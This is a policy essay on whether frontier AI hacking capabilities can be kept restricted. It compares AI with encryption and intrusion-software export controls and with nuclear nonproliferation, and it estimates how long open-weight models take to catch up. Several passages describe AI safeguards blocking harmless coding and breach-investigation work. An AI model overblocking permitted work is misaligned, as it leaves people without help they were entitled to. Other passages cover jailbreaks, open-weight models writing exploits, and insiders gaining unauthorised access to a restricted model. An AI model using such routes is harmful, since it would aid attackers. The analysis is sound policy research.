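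Officials also investigated Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer whose encryption program had spread abroad over the internet. His supporters showed how odd the rules were by printing the program's source code as a book, which was legal to export. Readers abroad could scan the pages to recreate the program. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

*Bernstein v. United States* tested whether the controls were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it let officials block speech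 before it happened. The majority objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion and that the system lacked firm deadlines and proper court review.

People often cite the case as settling more than it did. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing. The lawsuit ended in 2003 with no final ruling on the new rules. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

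These rulings would probably help an AI researcher who wanted to publish training code or a paper. They would help less with a model's weights, because the *Bernstein* panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The panel's complaint about procedure applies more widely, since Lutnick's June order to Anthropic also relied on broad official discretion and gave the company no hearing.

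The encryption controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products sold abroad. American intelligence agencies presumably read more foreign messages as a result, though how many more is secret. The harms are easier to see, and some came much later. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use them.

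### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members extended these controls to tools for "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to steal data or take control. They were responding to reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

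The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because a researcher explaining a vulnerability to a vendor in another country often has to show how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

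The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands of licences. That autumn, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that it had sponsored, because its lawyers could not be sure that researchers could legally hand over the flaws they found. At the time, HP ran the Zero Day Initiative, which later supplied the independent flaw reports for the study of how quickly Glasswing companies patch.

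The department abandoned its draft, and the US renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. An American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and it included a broad exception for legitimate security work.

The rule had some effect on the spyware trade. Italy revoked the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. But the rule only lets governments refuse exports, and they don't always do so. Israel, which isn't a member, licensed the sale of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to many foreign governments, some of which used it against journalists.

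### Frontier AI beside the older technologies

The table compares the technologies that these four efforts tried to control with frontier AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Ballistic missiles | Encryption in the 1990s | Intrusion software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Engines, guidance parts, special materials | None | None | Many advanced chips for training, far fewer for use |
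| Cost of copying | Very high for each bomb | High for each missile | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for anyone who has the weights |
| Producers | Nine states | A few dozen states | Hundreds of companies and individuals | Companies, spy agencies, researchers, criminals | A few companies at the frontier, more of them close behind |
| Ease of verification | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Launches are visible, sales less so | Practically impossible | Practically impossible | Feasible for big data centres, very hard for copied weights |
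| Civilian value | Power and medicine, but not from the weapon itself | Similar rockets launch satellites | Very high | Security testing | Very high |
| Use for defence | Deterrence | Mainly deterrence | The product is a defence | Testing systems and proving that flaws are real | Finding and fixing flaws; slower to help against disease |
| Who holds it | States | Mostly states | Anyone | Companies, states and individuals | Companies, plus anyone who downloads open weights |
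| Policy that a close match supports | Control of inputs, with inspections | Common export limits among suppliers | Wide availability and freedom to publish | Licences with exemptions for defenders | Depends on where the weights are |

The last column has no single match because an AI model can change category. While a company trains a model and keeps the weights on its own servers, the model somewhat resembles a nuclear programme, since both need large facilities and have few producers. That supports tight security for weights and inspection of the biggest data centres. Once the weights are public, the model is much more like encryption software in 1995, and a government that tries to recall it will have about as little success as the US government had in stopping the spread of Zimmermann's software. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

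The missile regime is a precedent for an agreement among AI suppliers on what to withhold, which could begin without inspectors. The common scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic started drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is a modest step of that kind. But such an agreement binds only the suppliers who join. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights could supply what members withhold, as North Korea did with missiles, without breaking any promise.

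Controls on intrusion software are the closest precedent for controlling access to hacking skill. A model that writes exploits is a system for creating intrusion software, and the same people need it most for defence. Regulators risk repeating the same mistake if they write a rule around a technique that attackers and defenders share. The Wassenaar members repaired their rule by considering why someone was sharing the information, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly considers who is asking. This precedent supports checks on users, clear exemptions for reporting flaws, and consultation with security researchers before a rule takes effect.

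Experience with encryption controls supports leaving most defensive uses of AI open to everyone. It is also a reason to be wary of selling the public a deliberately weakened product, though the comparison is inexact. A 40-bit key made its user less safe, whereas a filtered answer from Fable 5 gives a programmer less help but leaves them no easier to attack than before.

### Chips as the new uranium

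Supporters of nuclear-style controls usually propose advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes a great many of them, and the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture but depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

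But chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden data centre is harder to detect than a hidden store of plutonium. Smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. AI Frontiers calls the nuclear regime an export cartel, and a cartel works only if outsiders can't get the product elsewhere. It considers the present concentration of chip-making temporary, because export controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Unlike the uranium used in a bomb, chips can also be reused, so the same chips can train one model after another.

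The biggest difference is that the computing power needed to reach any given level of AI skill keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, imagines a world in which the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon does keep falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. For AI, Toner estimates that a task can go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

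Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. If the US wants China to have fewer of the largest clusters, export controls on chips can help for years, because staying at the frontier takes more and more chips. But if the aim is to stop a novice from hacking a power grid, the target stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls, so chip controls can only delay when the novice gets the tool. Most of the public worries about Mythos concern fixed capabilities of this kind, for which chip controls are a weak substitute for the uranium controls used against nuclear proliferation.

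### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the fullest case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that states deter each other from seizing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. It also proposes that states compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces, and that they keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

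Their argument for the last of these depends on how many people have access. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten million would start an epidemic if a model made it easy. A public model with 100 million users would reach about ten such people, while one open to 10,000 vetted scientists would most likely reach none. The difference might not matter much if defenders could stop nearly every attempt, but a single success with a contagious disease could kill millions, so it is very important to reduce the number of people who can try.

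Three kinds of measures would limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. *Compute security* means tracking advanced chips to keep them from the wrong buyers. *Information security* means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. *AI safeguards* are technical measures to stop a model from helping with an attack. The measures support each other, since good safeguards are of little use on a stolen model. Rival powers share an interest in these measures, as they did when they agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither the United States nor China gains from a terrorist having a new pathogen.

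Toner accepts most of the premises, including that AI may soon make massively harmful attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. The disagreement is about how long access can be denied. Toner reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, and replies that as the cost of a given capability falls, this would require monitoring more and more people with less and less effect.

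The deterrence proposal, called *mutual assured AI malfunction* after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, has a separate problem. Under the proposal, a state that sought AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage its project, at first by covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but doubts that it would stop progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would be left, and the arrangement would become very unstable. Better security for weights and data centres, which nonproliferation needs, could make that situation more likely.

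### The case against it, and how it has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation almost entirely in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI will change society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, though they exclude military AI from this argument. For accidents with ordinary AI products, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because a country that builds an unsafe reactor suffers most of the damage itself.

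Critics of nonproliferation argue that it is impractical because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and criminals ignore licences. They also argue that it creates single points of failure. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw in a model can affect thousands of products, and a society that relied on keeping the model secret is unprepared when the weights leak.

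Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model can't reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a friendly email. Neither request is malicious by itself, and the model has no information about the plan that connects them. They conclude that the main defences belong at later stages of an attack, in email filters, browsers and staff training for this example, and in purchase screening in the case of biological weapons.

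They call the alternative *resilience*, which means reducing both the chance that a shock causes harm and the damage if it does. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, open models, and help for defenders adopting AI. They admit that open models could make things worse if superintelligence turned out to be real and hard to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

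Events in 2026 gave this argument mixed support. Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on its first day, which fits the warning about relying on a single barrier. The Fable 5 filter that blocked more harmless coding requests fits the warning about overly restrictive safeguards. But testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so safeguards on a hosted model may be less brittle than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Identity checks can also supply some of the context that a request lacks.

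Their claim that automatic bug-finding favours defenders also looks weaker now. They made it on the condition that the balance between attack and defence did not change. Since then, Mythos Preview's clearest advance has been in writing exploits, and maintainers have fallen far behind in patching the flaws Anthropic reports.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who found their view of AI and jobs persuasive but thought that the risks justified "extraordinary" government action. The paper gives three signs of such action: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't causing the harm, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The June order has all three features. Kapoor and Narayanan think each one should raise the standard of justification, and they ask supporters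 where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about hacking in the follow-up than in the original. They write that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, as early internet worms did, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They now accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ. But like Anthropic's researchers, they are encouraged by the history of fuzzers, which stayed free to download throughout.

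By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI "transformative" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they still expected the speed of the transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also announced a new research organisation and described resilience as the most neglected defence. They changed their emphasis more than they retreated from their earlier view, since a transformation can be both slow and large.

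*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since something new can also arrive slowly. Yet it suggests that the policies proposed by those it criticizes may be right, because such an unusual technology makes it more important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

The weak point in the case for resilience is that somebody has to pay for it and organise it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record at this. A better policy doesn't make a hospital safer if its machines remain unpatched. If the hospital's defences take five years to improve while attackers' tools take one, it needs some protection in the meantime.

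Toner's idea of an *adaptation buffer* addresses this better than either side's position alone. The buffer is essentially the diffusion lag, treated as time to prepare. Limited restrictions can lengthen it, and so can forecasts that give earlier warning. Defenders then have to use the time, for example to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Project Glasswing takes this approach for software.

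Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast. Her argument also excludes the danger of AI systems acting on their own, which people have much less experience of adapting to. For hacking by people, though, both sides' arguments now support roughly the same policy, a short delay. Toner says that many supporters of nonproliferation, when questioned, want a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a short delay if governments prepare during it. The two sides still disagree about how much force a government may use to gain another few months.

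### Sounding the alarm and writing the rules

Some people compare AI with nuclear weapons to convince an audience that the danger is serious. Others do it to design a rule based on one that worked before. A comparison can be good for one purpose and poor for the other.

The nuclear comparison has worked before as a way to get a warning heard. Between 1944 and 1951, statesmen seriously discussed giving control of the bomb to an international body, a proposal that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. Hatz counts this among the real uses of the analogy, because it makes bold ideas respectable enough to examine. But everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and there is no such agreement about the dangers of AI, so a warning that depends on the comparison mostly persuades people who were already worried.

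The nuclear comparison can also prompt the wrong reaction. Gibbons (2026), who studies nuclear nonproliferation, argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. The paper criticises three of them: the comparisons with nuclear command and control, nuclear safety, and the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project was a secret rush to build a weapon. A frightened government could treat nuclear history as a reason to restrict AI or as a reason to build it faster.

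Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear command and control partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. The comparison shows why it is bad for one person to hold so much responsibility, but it is misleading about how the harm happens. A missile does its damage within an hour of launch, whereas a released model does harm only when other people misuse it, perhaps for years afterwards. Requiring a second person to approve the release would make power less concentrated but would not affect how people then use the model.

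Three days earlier, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Maness, 2026) had defended the lessons of nuclear policy. Maness, a retired Air Force colonel, wants to apply them to AI to control existential risks and keep people accountable for decisions. The accountability argument is easier to defend than many critics of the analogy admit. The armed forces require two people for certain tasks with nuclear weapons and fit the weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code. Neither practice depends on uranium being scarce, and an AI company could adopt a version of either to control access to its weights. The lessons are harder to apply to existential risk, because deterrence works on leaders who fear retaliation. Terrorists may not fear it, and an AI system that escapes control has no home territory to retaliate against.

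*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that all-out nuclear war is too simple a comparison for AI and that nuclear winter is a better one, because its damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Nuclear winter also fits the 2026 cases better, since the bank run that financial authorities feared would spread in this way.

The features in the table matter more for writing rules than the scale of the danger does. A rule that works by counting scarce material can't transfer to a file that people copy for free, however dangerous the file is. Many scholars in Hatz's review reach this conclusion about an "IAEA for AI", citing the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of development, and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Knowing this saves governments from spending ten years building a copy of an institution that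 won't transfer.

The rules that transfer best to AI come from nuclear power stations, which get far less attention than bombs. An operator has to show that a reactor is safe enough before running it, and some scholars want AI developers to show in advance that specific risks stay below a set limit. Nuclear operators also report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, and special liability laws require them to carry insurance. A government can impose all this on companies in its own territory without first reaching an agreement with China.

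LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as was the case with nuclear weapons. Domestic governance is also more practical at the moment, since the companies that restricted their models in 2026 are all American and already show those models to government testers.

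## How long restricted access can hold back a capability

Toner's adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders get enough done before it runs out. By late 2026, rough figures existed for both the buffer's length and the speed of patching, and patching was too slow outside a few well-staffed companies.

### How far behind the other models are

Testers usually measure the diffusion lag by finding the first closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then counting the months between the two releases.

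In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this gap for hacking. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has few such networks, and because a model can get stuck on one if it lacks hacking skill or if it loses track of a long plan.

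CAISI, the US testing centre, reached a similar result by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several tests using a statistical technique from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability. GLM-5.2's hacking skill again matched that of Opus 4.6, though its general ability only matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Lyptus Research rated 291 hacking tasks by how long they take a person, according to The Decoder.

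Epoch AI uses indexes that combine many benchmarks to track how far open models lag behind closed ones. On its general index, the gap has averaged 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to compare GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, with the best closed models. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and treated public and private benchmarks separately.

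| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
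| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The hacking estimates agree quite well, given how different the methods are. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

Some of the shorter estimates may be too short, because models can do better on public tests than on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did much worse than even Opus 4.6 on a private programming test written by CAISI. Like a private test, an attacker's target is a problem the model hasn't seen before.

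When an open-weight model catches up, it has few working safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it. It is also cheaper than Opus 4.6, with AISI putting the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6.

### Whether anyone has caught up with Mythos

An average lag is a poor guide to how quickly others can match an unusually big jump. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

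The first evidence, from Kimi K3, was reassuring. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it could not write a full exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest models wrote 20 on average. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only Mythos Preview had done in early April.

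A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This lead is less alarming than it sounds, because CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Epoch AI suspects that the top models are already at or near its ceiling. GLM-5.3 scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which is harder.

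Then on 8 December AISI reported that an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests of both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. The two models did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

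Mythos 5 is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so open-weight developers took about seven months from the April announcement to match what Anthropic had withheld, at least for attacks on networks. In April, CMS noted a fear that this would happen within six months, which was roughly right. The short end of Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months now looks right. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind at writing browser exploits, where its predecessor did worst.

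The lag can be shorter than this if a rival company sells a comparable model. By the summer, four closed models that anyone could buy access to had completed The Last Ones. Because of their safeguards, an attacker still needed a jailbreak or a verified account to benefit fully, but those are easier to get than a place in Project Glasswing.

### Whether cheap models could find the same flaws

Some people argued in April that the lag had never been long. Within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws.

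Fort gave eight models only the faulty function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) from the FreeBSD operating system, explained what it did and which data came from the network, and asked them to check it for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked out the whole problem, while another called the code robust.

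Ten days after the announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the flaws with less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. The five were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model had eight attempts per flaw. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 attempts, and none of those three explained the flaw completely.

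The results improved a lot when Semgrep narrowed the search to the faulty function, as Fort had. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then found the FreeBSD problem in all eight attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen model found it in six.

The hint matters because in real work nobody knows which function is faulty. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function but also flags three in ten of the others will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone then has to find the real flaw among them.

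Fort's results show that this is a real problem. After a reader pointed out the problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Three models called the repaired code vulnerable every time, and only one never did. Fort accepts that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves, but argues that most of the value comes from the system that chooses where a model looks and filters its results. The Decoder describes another replication, in which Vidoc Security paired GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with an open-source coding agent.

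Semgrep's test may instead understate what a cheap model can do, since eight attempts are not many. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, though these presumably covered much more than one file. With a good system around it and a large budget, a cheap model might do far better. AISLE had such results before Mythos Preview existed, when its system found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 5 in curl.

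Even in April, there was hardly any lag in recognising a flaw in a given piece of code. The restriction held back the ability to search a large program without being overwhelmed by false alarms, and to turn the flaws found there into attacks.

### Distillation

A restriction can also lengthen the lag by preventing distillation, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

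How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models is disputed. In June, researchers at the data company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

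Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. Many developers do distil models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

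The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. This is plausible, because the public American models block much exploit work, so a rival training on their outputs would see few examples of it. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on Fable 5 and similar models slow down competitors as well as criminals.

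A developer can train a model to hack without using another model's answers. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, with feedback on whether each attempt worked. Restrictions on American models don't prevent this kind of training, but chip controls might slow it down because it takes computing power.

### Theft and the first-day intruders

Anyone who stole a restricted model's weights would get its capabilities immediately. Getting into someone else's account does less damage but is much easier.

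A small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, summarises Bloomberg's account. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The members guessed the model's online location from what they knew about Anthropic's earlier practices, some of which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

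The group reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks without attacking anyone, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The intruders seem to have been more curious than malicious, but it is a bad sign for the monitoring that they could use such a closely guarded model for that long.

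David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

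Lindner also concluded that if a random online group had got in, China must have too. The group had help from an insider, so its success doesn't prove that China got in. But an intelligence service can also recruit insiders, and it wouldn't show a reporter that it had access. For the most capable attackers, the lag may therefore be much shorter than the estimates for open-weight models.

### How much defenders can patch in that time

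How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders patch and on whether some of them are left out. A simple, illustrative calculation shows how these two factors interact. It assumes that defenders know about all the flaws at the start.

Let *h* be the patching half-life, meaning the time it takes to fix half of the remaining flaws. Let *L* be the lag, and let *e* be the share of software whose maintainers have no access to the model and leave their flaws unpatched. When the lag runs out, the share of flaws still open is

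*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.5^(*L*/*h*)

If the number of open flaws halves every two months, it halves three times during a six-month lag. If all maintainers have access, 12.5% of the flaws are still open when the lag ends. If 30% of the software belongs to maintainers without access, about 39% are still open (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125).

| Half-life | Lag | Still open if nobody is left out | Still open if 30% of software is left out |
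|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 months | 12.5% | 39% |
| 2 months | 12 months | 1.6% | 31% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 1.6% | 31% |
| 7.5 months | 6 months | 57% | 70% |

Patching twice as fast lowers the unpatched share exactly as much as doubling the lag, but neither can bring it below the excluded share. In the 39% case, doubling the lag to a year lowers the unpatched share only to 31%, whereas reducing the excluded share from 30% to 10% lowers it to 21%. On these assumptions, a government that can do either should help the excluded maintainers before trying to extend the lag by six months. However, each new group with access makes a leak more likely, and a leak would shorten the lag.

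The assumption about excluded maintainers is too pessimistic, since many of them received reports from Anthropic and could use public models. Assuming a two-month half-life is far too optimistic for open-source software.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 629 patches by 2 November. Even if all those patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. As a rough estimate, that implies a half-life of at least seven and a half months, as in the last row of the table, unless maintainers made many patches that Anthropic didn't know about.

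Well-staffed companies fix bugs much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Half a year is plenty of time for a company like that to patch its software.

A patch also has to reach users, and in Verizon's 2025 figures organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. If the rest stay open indefinitely, a longer lag before the public gets the capability will not get them fixed.

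Attackers can now use the time between the publication of a fix and its installation by users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with Firefox, whose public source code reveals fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives several months as the usual wait before detailed bug reports become public. That wait now gives much less protection to people who update slowly.

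Finding more flaws can hurt defenders, because each fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw. Restricting access to the strongest model doesn't help, because an open-weight model is already good enough to use these hints.

### What an open-weight release gives defenders

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as a risk only briefly, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks of testing. If defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every two months, they would fix about 16% in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable models. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

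The company argued that defenders needed open tools because attackers already had them. It offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If the scans are effective, they reduce the excluded share *e* in a way that Glasswing did not. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models' safeguards stopped them from helping.

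Attackers benefit too. In the same week as the GLM-5.3 announcement, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. On balance, an open-weight release helps most where maintainers have been left out of restricted access and can patch quickly once they know about a flaw. It does the most damage where maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, as in much of open-source software in 2026.

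### The warnings of June and August

In June an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models capable of overwhelming the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). On 27 August more than 100 people, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

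The signatories sell both the models and the defences, so they profit if companies take the letter seriously. The intelligence agencies don't have that motive, though they also break into other countries' networks. Both groups' timing fits the independent measurements. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company within a month of the agencies' warning, and an open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on harder networks before the end of the year. The claim that such models could overwhelm a government's defences goes beyond what the tests show. AISI's older networks had no defenders, and the new ones include one that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

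In October critical flaws came to light so quickly that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, and links to a report that emergency responders were strained. Lambert thought the strain could mean that the system was working, because more people were being brought in to patch things. Successful defenders would also produce a surge in disclosures, even though attackers can exploit the disclosed flaws, so the number of disclosures doesn't show which side is gaining. A count of successful break-ins would be a much better guide.

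## The cryptography findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, described no method, and dated the discoveries only to "recent months".

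Anthropic had kept the details of software flaws private before, but its policy set a deadline for publishing them. The joint statement sets none.

### What public-key cryptography protects

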